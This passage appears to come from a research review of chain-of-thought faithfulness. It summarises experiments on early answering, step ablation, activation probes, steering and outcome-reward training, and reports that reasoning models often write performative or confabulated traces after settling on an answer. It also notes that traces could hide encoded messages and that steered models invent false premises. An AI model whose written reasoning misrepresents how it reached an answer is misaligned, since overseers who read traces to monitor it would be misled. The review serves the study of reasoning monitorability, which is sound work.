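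### Longer traces from reasoning models

Four-sentence traces from 2023 are a weak guide to models trained with reinforcement learning to write long ones. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, answer before they had finished reasoning. They used questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A monitor model read the same partial traces and reported an answer only if the text had indicated one.

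On MMLU-Redux, the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could predict it. On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers and the monitor's predictions both started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the two improved. A value near 0 means that the text revealed an answer about as quickly as the model reached it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185.

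This is the split by difficulty that we would expect from the reward. But the experiment compares tasks, and both models had already finished training, so we can't conclude from it whether a model that had never had to write its reasoning would show the same pattern.

The starting point of an early-answering curve, where the model has no trace, is also hard to measure because models may reason even when asked for only the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared asking for the final answer alone with forcing it by writing the opening of the answer and stopping the model after 16 tokens. Even when the request forbade any working, 29 open models wrote longer answers about a third of the time, and many of these contained reasoning. On the competition problems of MATH-500, long answers to requests for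 the answer alone were right 38.0% of the time. Forced answers to the same questions were right 17.7% of the time, and answers after full reasoning 46.9%.

Whether an experiment requests a direct answer or forces one can change its conclusion. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. Step-by-step reasoning improved its score by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced answers. A model that is only asked for a direct answer may still write out its reasoning, which can lead an experimenter to conclude that a trace adds little.

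### Testing single steps

Early answering treats the trace as one growing block of text. To find out which steps matter, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, change the numbers in a single step by small random amounts and force an answer immediately after it. They do this first with the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the model needs the step. They then change the numbers in the earlier steps as well, which tests whether the step can lead to the answer by itself. If $\Delta$ is the difference in the probability of the original answer between the intact and altered versions of step $s$, the True-Thinking Score is

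$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{earlier steps intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{earlier steps altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose a trace calculates 168 and repeats it later. Altering the repeat might change the answer's probability by only 0.02 if the first 168 is left intact, but by 0.40 if the first is altered too. The repeat's score is the average of these effects, 0.21. A test that always left the earlier steps intact would have measured only the 0.02 effect, making the repeat seem unimportant.

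Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. In an updated version of the paper that covers recent models, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on competition mathematics were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. A few steps had large effects. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, steps averaged about 0.03 on harder competition problems, but 2.3% scored above 0.7.

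Causal and decorative steps were mixed throughout the traces, although later steps tended to score higher. This doesn't fit a simple picture where a model reasons up to some point and then only appears to reason. Some decorative steps were self-checks. A model could write a correct check and still give the wrong answer that an altered earlier step implied.

Removing decorative steps also preserved most of the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested this by cutting the lower-scoring half of the steps and asking for an answer again, whereas cutting high-scoring steps quickly reduced accuracy. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 traces with the lower-scoring steps removed. Its average trace on held-out competition problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy was still 88%.

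Some steps that look decorative on this test may have mattered later. The model has to answer immediately after the step, so the test doesn't measure how a plan would have affected the answer through the calculation it led to. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared forced answers with resampling, which avoids this problem. They let a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model continue freely 100 times from each sentence. They then compared the final answers from runs containing the sentence with those from runs in which the model had written something different in its place.

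Calculations appeared most important with forced answers, but with resampling, plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, had larger effects. The test used only 20 traces on ten problems that the model found hard, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The difference between the two results does explain why removing a step from a finished trace can't settle whether the step influenced the answer, because the model no longer needs a plan once the calculation it prompted is written down.

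Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling to look for consequential steps. At each point in a trace, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many reached the original final answer. The advantage of a step $a$ after the text $s$ is

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching that answer from $s$ and $Q(s, a)$ is the probability once the step has been added. A step is consequential if the data give at least 95% confidence that it moved the probability, up or down, by more than 10 points. In one geometry problem, a step that found a sign error raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step that sounded almost the same had no effect.

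Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in ordinary step-by-step answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the share was even lower in its thinking mode. Responses to the hardest competition problems nearly always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems often contained none. When the model judged who was in the wrong in 100 everyday anecdotes, 58% of its traces had a consequential step, but only 15% did when the prompt suggested an answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports the same test on GPT-OSS-20B. When the prompt suggested an answer, training for more monitorable reasoning raised the number of consequential passages per trace from 0.41 to 0.60, but the traces also grew longer, and these passages made up a smaller share of the text.

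The other 98% of steps may still have been necessary. A model might be unable to compute 14 × 12 − 20 without writing, but always write the product correctly. Every continuation would then reach 148, so no step would raise the probability, yet the model would fail without its written working. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression, but they are less careful when they explain why thinking mode improves accuracy. The share of responses likely to succeed from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%, and they describe this as problems being solved before the response begins. The continuations still included all the remaining reasoning, so the increase shows only that the model would reliably solve the problem, perhaps by writing out the steps.

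### What a forced answer leaves open

If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short as it does after the full trace, the answer was already available at the cut. The model may still have used the rest of the trace to check that answer, and might have changed it if the check had failed.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to identify steps that the model wrote after it seemed to have settled on an answer. Replacing the text of those steps with text from elsewhere changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This is better evidence of performative reasoning than an early answer alone. However, the replacement text is unlikely to point to a specific error in the solution, as a real failed check would.

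A cut that changes the answer is also ambiguous. The cut may have removed a result the model needed, or a plan for finding it. It also removed token positions, which can help a model even when they hold only filler. CIR has the same weakness because it compares traces of different lengths.

The prompt that forces an early answer can itself distort the result, because the model would not normally have written it. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues could predict the final answer from the activations with increasing accuracy as the trace went on, while forced answers barely improved for much of the trace. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be part of the reason. If so, early answering would overstate how much reasoning these models still had to do.

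Edited traces are also unfamiliar text to the model. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that, in decision-making tasks, inserting text the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects compared with resampling until the model produced the desired content itself. Deleting a sentence can also leave its content in place, because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many resamples it takes to remove the content before they measure its effect.

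### Whether a faithful trace has to decide the answer

The blogger nostalgebraist takes the objection to edited traces further in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*. In the post's thought experiment, an experimenter asks you what language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to give the answer. If you honestly answer "French", you contradict the explanation spoken in your voice, and a planted-mistake test would count that as unfaithful.

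The analogy fits best if the model can tell that the words aren't its own. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) reports that models asked to spot edits to the first half of a trace mostly did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. The models may have been poor at reporting edits as instructed, and a model can disagree with an edit without detecting it. Still, the result makes it less likely that models routinely discount planted text because they recognise it as not their own.

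The same post also argues that a trace can be faithful without the causal path these experiments test, from question to trace to answer. If a model works out an easy answer while reading the question, the trace and the answer can both reflect that earlier computation. Cutting the trace would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the trace might be accurate. A flat early-answering curve for a required trace on an easy question is therefore good evidence that the answer didn't need the trace, but much weaker evidence that the trace misdescribes how the model reached the answer.

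A causal path from the trace to the answer is also not enough to show that the visible argument drives the answer. The answer could depend entirely on something in the trace that a reader would miss, such as a message encoded in the wording, while the visible argument gives a different reason. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrases should have destroyed most messages of that kind, yet accuracy barely changed.

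## Reading the answer from internal activations

Forcing an early answer interrupts the model with an unfamiliar prompt. Researchers can avoid this by reading the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token, while the model writes its trace as usual. If they can predict the final answer from the activations well before they can from the text, the model may have settled on it early.

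### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to do this reading. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest kind needs only two averages. The researcher has the model answer several hundred questions and records its activation at one fixed point, such as the last token before the trace. Averaging the activations that preceded a "yes" gives $\mu_{\text{yes}}$, and averaging those that preceded a "no" gives $\mu_{\text{no}}$. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

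$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The score for a new question is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the new activation. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then $w$ is their difference, (2, −1). An activation of (2.5, 1) scores 0.66 and one of (1, 2.5) scores −0.08, so the first is more likely to precede a "yes".

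Researchers often report a probe's AUC, measured on questions left out of its training. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random "yes" case a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The probe has to predict the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. In one set of tests in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), the model was right 84.4% of the time, but its internal preference among the possible answers, once stable, always matched the answer it went on to give.

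### Reading an answer and using it

Activations can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation $x$ while the model is running:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and the sign sets the direction. If the model relies on what the probe reads, steering towards "no" should make it answer "no" more often.

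In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probes could detect whether a model adding two long numbers had a digit to carry, but shifting the activations along the probes' directions did not change the sum in the right way. A more flexible method learned which part of the activation to swap between two sums, but it produced the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 pairs, even in the fully trained model. The model may not use the information the probes found, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place.

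A probe that seems to detect a decision can also be detecting only the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They read the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. A probe for the next candidate to be named was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

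This doesn't make every answer probe unreliable. When Han and colleagues tested a reasoning model on MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the model, task and probe type together, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. An early reading is stronger evidence when the model isn't about to name the answer.

### Answers readable before the first word

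In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed probes at the last token before the trace. They used five instruction-tuned models, none of which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step". The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

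The researchers also took correct responses and either removed the trace or replaced it with one that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average.

| Task | Accuracy gain from trace | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing trace | Answers changed by misleading trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
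| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the models rarely needed the trace, but a misleading one changed most of their answers. An answer can therefore be available before the trace and still be changed by it. On logical deduction, the probes were weakest, but removing the trace changed few correct answers. A weak probe doesn't show that the model needs to write its reasoning, because the model may compute the answer at a later token or represent it in a way the probe can't read.

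*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives a small example of an early preference that didn't last. In 15 of 22 runs, a tool that describes activations in words produced "walk" before the model had written its choice. The model went on to choose "drive", the correct answer, in six runs, and the tool had produced "walk" in five of them.

### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues then took questions the models had answered correctly and steered the models towards the wrong answer at every token after the prompt. A large enough push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, so they compared the results with steering by random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe's direction.

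Steering in a random direction also changed many answers. The rate generally levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce on a balanced yes-or-no task, so changing half of the answers is not by itself evidence that steering has found the model's answer. But the probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less.

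When steering produced a wrong answer, the trace often failed in one of two ways. In what Cox and colleagues call confabulation, the model invented a premise that supported the new answer. One model, judging a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Another model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

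In a random sample of 200 traces classified by a language model, 47 were confabulations, 40 were non-entailments, and 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The share with both faults rose with steering strength, which suggests that steering was partly damaging the models, though damage is a less convincing explanation for coherent arguments built on one well-chosen false premise.

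Cox and colleagues take the non-entailments as evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. However, they were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the final word directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

### Early decisions in reasoning models

In GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, the probes were much weaker on three of the four tasks. On anachronisms the AUC was still above 0.9, but steering had almost no more effect than a random push. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the answer depend more on the trace, though one model and one steering method are weak evidence for that.

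Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the first word of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both tests. The probes became less accurate early in the trace and recovered by its end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

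At the strongest settings, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and which way the model was steered. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one case, a user asked for a song and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it justified setting the volume to 100 in its reasoning and then did so.

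Steering worked better on Qwen3-4B when the model wrote a reasoning trace. On one test, steering produced a tool call in 62% of cases with a trace and 29% without one. Writing a trace shouldn't have made the decision easier to change if the decision was already fixed and the trace only accompanied it. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the response, so some of the effect may have reached the decision through the trace.

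Early predictions of this kind can also come from the wording of the prompt. If no suitable tool is listed, a classifier could guess the decision without access to the model. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose whether to act or abstain, classifiers given only the text accounted for much of the signal that probes appeared to find before the model reasoned. Among prompts from the same family, the probes did little or no better than probes trained on shuffled labels until the model had reasoned.

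### Reasoning Theater

The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* suggested that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B had often reached the answer to MMLU-Redux questions long before it appeared in their traces. Boppana and colleagues used probes to check this without interrupting the models.

A simple probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice among four options only 31.9% of the time. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines the activations from the trace so far. They trained it on traces cut at random points so that it would work at any stage. It averaged 88.0% accuracy across all positions in the trace. An identical probe trained on random labels got 28.2%, so the attention probe was probably reading the answer from the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

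The table compares the probe with the text monitor from the forced-answer experiment. Performativity is again the difference between their rates of improvement over the trace. The table also shows the effect of stopping the trace once the probe's confidence reached a threshold (95% for DeepSeek-R1) and taking its prediction as the answer.

| Model and test | Performativity | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
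| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The probe showed the same difference between the two tests as the forced answers, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on MMLU-Redux performative, but say explicitly that they don't mean the models are being deceptive.

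The performativity score compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve. If the probe were always 30 points ahead, the score would be 0, even though the activations always revealed more than the text. The probe was somewhat ahead on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers also told the monitor to be cautious, which would have delayed its predictions on both tests. They trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, and the GPT-OSS probe averaged 50.7% on GPQA-Diamond, so it may have missed answers that the model had already reached.

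Larger models settled on an answer earlier for the same questions. The researchers trained probes for four smaller models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Average accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64.5% for 7 billion, 71.8% for 14 billion and 73.4% for 32 billion. The smallest model's answer was almost unreadable at first and became clear only in the second half of the trace. This fits the idea that a question is harder for a model that knows less. However, many probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to train properly, so the comparison between the middle sizes is unreliable.

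### Backtracking and changes of mind

A model that has settled on an answer might still write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" out of habit. Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

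Such phrases therefore indicate that the model was less certain during that response. In one trace about Python, DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer for an older version of the language. At step 38, its reasoning mentioned the version difference, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

Activation probes are a poor guide to when the model changes its mind. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and results for GPT-OSS were inconsistent. The results also depended on the length of the window and the size of shift that counted. The probe reads activations from the written text, so an expression of doubt could itself lower the probe's confidence.

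### Settling on an answer, step by step

Li and colleagues compared internal commitment with the text at every step for nine models on seven reasoning tests. They used the logit lens, which needs no trained probe and applies the model's output stage directly to an earlier layer's activation to see which word it would produce. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet.

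Suppose a trace has six steps, the probability passes 0.3 at step 2, and the answer appears in the text at step 5. The two measures agree at step 1, when neither has reached the answer, and at steps 5 and 6, when both have, so agreement is 50%. The average across all models and tests was 61.9%, but agreement varied widely between tests. One model reached 91.4% on a symbolic logic test, and another reached 4.4% on a planning task.

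Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches as confabulated steps, in which the answer's probability hardly changed. (Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for invented premises.) In a check of 1,704 such steps, the average probability was 0.85 and the leading answer never changed. Cutting a trace at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. This is good evidence that models often continue writing after they have settled on an answer.

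The 58.0% is a less reliable estimate of how often this happens. The definition requires only a mismatch and a stable probability, so it also covers steps where the text has mentioned the correct answer and the internal probability stays low. Li and colleagues note that their categories overlap and that their measure tracks a single answer token. Because the measure tracks the correct answer, it would miss a model's early commitment to a wrong one.

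One of their examples shows how the logit lens can miss knowledge of the answer. A model used an inequality to work out that the minimum value was 16, but the probability of "16" stayed at 0 until the next step stated the conclusion. The lens seems to have picked up the word about to be written, which is the problem Han and colleagues describe.

Li and colleagues tested whether the signal affected the answer by removing the answer word's direction from the activations. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was right in 55% of cases on the planning task. That was the largest effect they found, and it came from only 20 problems. They also tried four strengths of removal and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. Some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect was damage to the model's writing.

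### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles. They forced an answer after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence, $p_i$. The boundary $i^*$ is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every trace has a largest rise, so finding one doesn't prove that the change was sudden. But in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's traces, depending on the test, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's.

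The researchers then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on harder competition problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

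Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But in their own experiment, altering half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, which limits this claim. The comparison also made the early numbers look more influential, because after altering them the researchers cut off the rest of the trace, where the model could have corrected the error.

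The researchers trained a probe on GPT-OSS 20B's activations from one mathematics test. The probe recognised the settled state within two sentences of the boundary in 92% of the model's traces on that test, and in 69% to 97% of its traces on three other tests. When the researchers stopped the model after five consecutive positive readings, it kept 98% of its accuracy on the original test and wrote 26% fewer tokens.

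### How far difficulty explains the pattern

The reward should lead to more performative reasoning on easy questions. Results from Boppana and colleagues fit this prediction, as do those from Cox and colleagues, whose probes were weakest on logical deduction. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task. Li and colleagues found that confabulated steps were the most common mismatch on both easy and hard tests.

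These findings conflict less than they seem to. Scalena and colleagues excluded every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the cases where difficulty should matter most. They also studied when the model settled on an answer, while the clearest contrast in *Reasoning Theater* is at the start of the trace. A model can need its early reasoning to solve a hard problem and then keep writing long after it has the answer.

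Difficulty also affects how long the search lasts. GPT-OSS 20B's mathematics traces averaged 688 tokens when the model was confident in another answer before its final one, and 306 when it went straight to its final answer.

Li and colleagues report that reasoning improved accuracy most on tests where the text and the internal signal agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). This result depends on the planning task, without which the correlation is +0.09 and not statistically significant.

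### Comparisons across training

Most of this evidence comes from models that had already finished training. In their main experiments, Cox and colleagues used instruction-tuned models that reasoned because they were prompted to, so these results show that early answers can arise without a reasoning requirement in reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Agreement between the text and the internal signal hardly changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion. Most of that fall came from a single test. The kind of mismatch changed more clearly. In the largest pair, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, while strong disagreements between the text and the internal signal rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. But the trained versions learned by imitating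 those traces, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or of requiring visible reasoning.

Studies that follow models through reinforcement learning have found little change in what probes can read. In the addition experiments, probes read carries about equally well before and after training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that probes detected arithmetic errors equally well throughout training, although the model's accuracy improved. In *Why2Speak*, the decision became readable at the same stage in the original model and in two versions trained with different rewards.

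None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with and without a reasoning requirement. An early answer in a trained reasoning model could come from its pretraining, the ease of the question or the reward, and probe results can't distinguish between these causes.

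## Training runs that require reasoning and reward only the answer

The most direct test of what a reasoning requirement does is to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with written reasoning and once without. Yu and colleagues did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, rewarding only the answer. They tracked two scores during training. CIR is high when the model's answer changes as it is given more of the reasoning trace, and SR is high when another model can get the answer from the trace without seeing the question.

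### Forty tasks before and after training

Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They trained it separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzle and exercise with automatic checkers, and avoided tasks that it always or never solved before training. Each run used GRPO with 20,000 questions, eight responses per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

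The requirement came from a prompt much like DeepSeek's, with placeholder text between the "think" and "answer" tags. The paper describes no format reward, so the pressure to write a reasoning trace was probably weaker than in DeepSeek's training, where correct tags received as much reward as a correct answer.

RLVR improved accuracy, but the traces often became less important to the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Scores before training partly predicted scores after it, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This fits the "rich-get-richer" account of reinforcement learning, in which training mostly amplifies what a model already does.

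Training affected the traces differently depending on the task. In the geometry task, the model had to find the point where the three altitudes of a triangle meet. After training, it wrote out slopes and line equations and calculated where the lines crossed, and both scores rose. In the matrix task, it had to apply a list of operations to a small grid of numbers. Accuracy also improved, but the trace shrank to a plan that repeated the operations in words, without showing any of the intermediate grids. On a related task, the trained model correctly noted that rotating a matrix by 810 degrees is the same as rotating it by 90, named a method for doing so, and then gave its answer without showing the steps.

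Some traces contained even less. For futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B wrote only that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell. By the end of training on the same puzzle, Llama 3.2-3B, a model from another developer, wrote "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt. So pretraining doesn't always prevent obvious filler, at least when the prompt contains some to copy.

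When CIR is near 0, the trace contributed little to the answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively decided on its answer before it starts the trace, which is one possible explanation. But CIR can also be 0 when the model hasn't settled on an answer. For example, if it were guessing at a puzzle it couldn't solve, it might give its answer a probability of 5% at both the start and the end of the trace.

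### The same training without reasoning

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B again to test whether it needed to write out any reasoning, which the low scores alone didn't show. This time the prompt asked for the answer directly and allowed no reasoning tokens, and everything else stayed the same.

They then split the tasks by the traces' final scores in the original runs. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, models trained with reasoning were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than models trained without it. On the remaining tasks, they were about 18 points more accurate.

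CIR is calculated by cutting up the traces of one trained model, while the accuracy gap comes from training a second model that never wrote a trace. Both measures show that reasoning matters on the same tasks, which makes it less likely that the low CIR scores are an artefact of forcing the model to answer early. On the low-scoring tasks, the model had learned to produce text that it didn't need and that barely affected its answers.

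The control forbids reasoning instead of making it optional, so it can't show whether a model free to choose would have stopped writing out its reasoning on the low-scoring tasks or continued on the others. The cap of 1,024 tokens may also have made reasoning look less useful on puzzles that take a long search.

### Other models and harder mathematics

The traces were no more reliable in the other models. At 1.5 billion parameters, most tasks ended with low CIR and SR. At 7 billion, CIR still ended near 0 on some tasks, but SR generally rose. This combination isn't surprising, because a more capable model can write a clearer account of a solution without needing it to reach the answer. Llama 3.2-3B also had low scores on many tasks. Replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO on five tasks made little difference, and models trained with the two algorithms wrote the same futoshiki sentence word for word.

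On the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, by contrast, Qwen2.5-3B's CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and its SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while its accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Among the 40 ReasoningGym tasks, the two scores rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Smaller improvements often came with a fall in SR. Across all the tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57), but only weakly with gains in CIR (0.17, not statistically significant).

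This is close to the split by difficulty expected when only the answer is rewarded. However, a large accuracy gain is only a rough sign that a task needs written steps, since a model could also learn a shortcut that works very well.

The paper's example from MATH also shows that higher scores don't guarantee sound reasoning. The question asks for the area between two V-shaped lines, $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x| + 3$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model's trace wrongly describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. The correct answer may be luck, or the model may have already had the answer and found a calculation to match.

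### Reasoning that returns without being required

In Yu and colleagues' control, a model trained to answer directly had no space to write out its reasoning. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied models that were told not to think but could still write text of any length before answering.

The researchers used three sizes of Qwen3, a model with two modes. In thinking mode, it writes a long trace between "think" tags. In no-thinking mode, the prompt template inserts an empty pair of tags, and the model goes straight to its response, which can still include some working. They trained the models in no-thinking mode on mathematics problems, using GRPO and a reward that depended only on the final answer. They tested the models on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

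The eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The smaller models changed in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues call this thinking leakage, because the models seemed to be recovering habits from their thinking mode instead of learning new ones.

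They measured the resemblance by comparing the probability the original model assigned to each response after a thinking prompt with the probability it assigned to the same response after a no-thinking prompt. By this measure, the trained model's responses looked more like thinking than the original model's no-thinking responses did in 94% of pairs, where 50% would mean no change.

To test whether the old habits caused the improvement, the researchers also exchanged activations between the two models. They found eight directions at each layer that separated the original model's two modes. As the trained model generated responses, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy and cut the average response from about 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Replacing activations along eight other directions, the ones along which they varied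 most, removed 22% of the gain. The reverse exchange gave the original model half of the gain.

This is good evidence that the gain came largely from abilities the model already had. It is weaker evidence about whether the answers depended on the written reasoning, because the exchange changed the model's activations at every token and could have affected the answer directly as well as through that reasoning.

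### Why the reward favours thinking

The reward doesn't score thinking directly, so Zhu and colleagues looked for the training pressure on it in GRPO's advantages. They sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions from the original eight-billion-parameter model and divided them into groups of five. Right answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. Once the rewards are standardized within a group, the advantages depend only on how many of the five answers were right. The table compares the advantages with the judge's scores. A response's score is the percentage of comparisons in which it looked more like thinking than another response from the whole sample.

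| Right answers in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advantage of each right answer | +1.79 | +1.10 | +0.73 | +0.45 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | −0.45 | −0.73 | −1.10 | −1.79 |
| Resemblance to thinking, right answers | 57.8% | 54.3% | 46.8% | 40.5% |
| Resemblance to thinking, wrong answers | 51.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% | 38.0% |

Across the table, harder questions drew responses that looked more like thinking, and right answers to them had the largest advantages. This is a weak explanation by itself, because the questions differ in other ways too. The comparison within each column is more informative because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the update depends on how the right responses to a question differ from the wrong ones. In every column, the right responses looked more like thinking than the wrong ones did, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points.

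These differences are small, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether they were enough to shift the model towards thinking mode. On a scale where 1 is the full distance between the modes, a single training step shifted the activations by 0.0075. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, so that credit no longer depended on whether the answer was right, the shift was −0.0022. When they reinforced every response equally, it was 0.0006. By the end of the full training run, the shift had reached 0.56.

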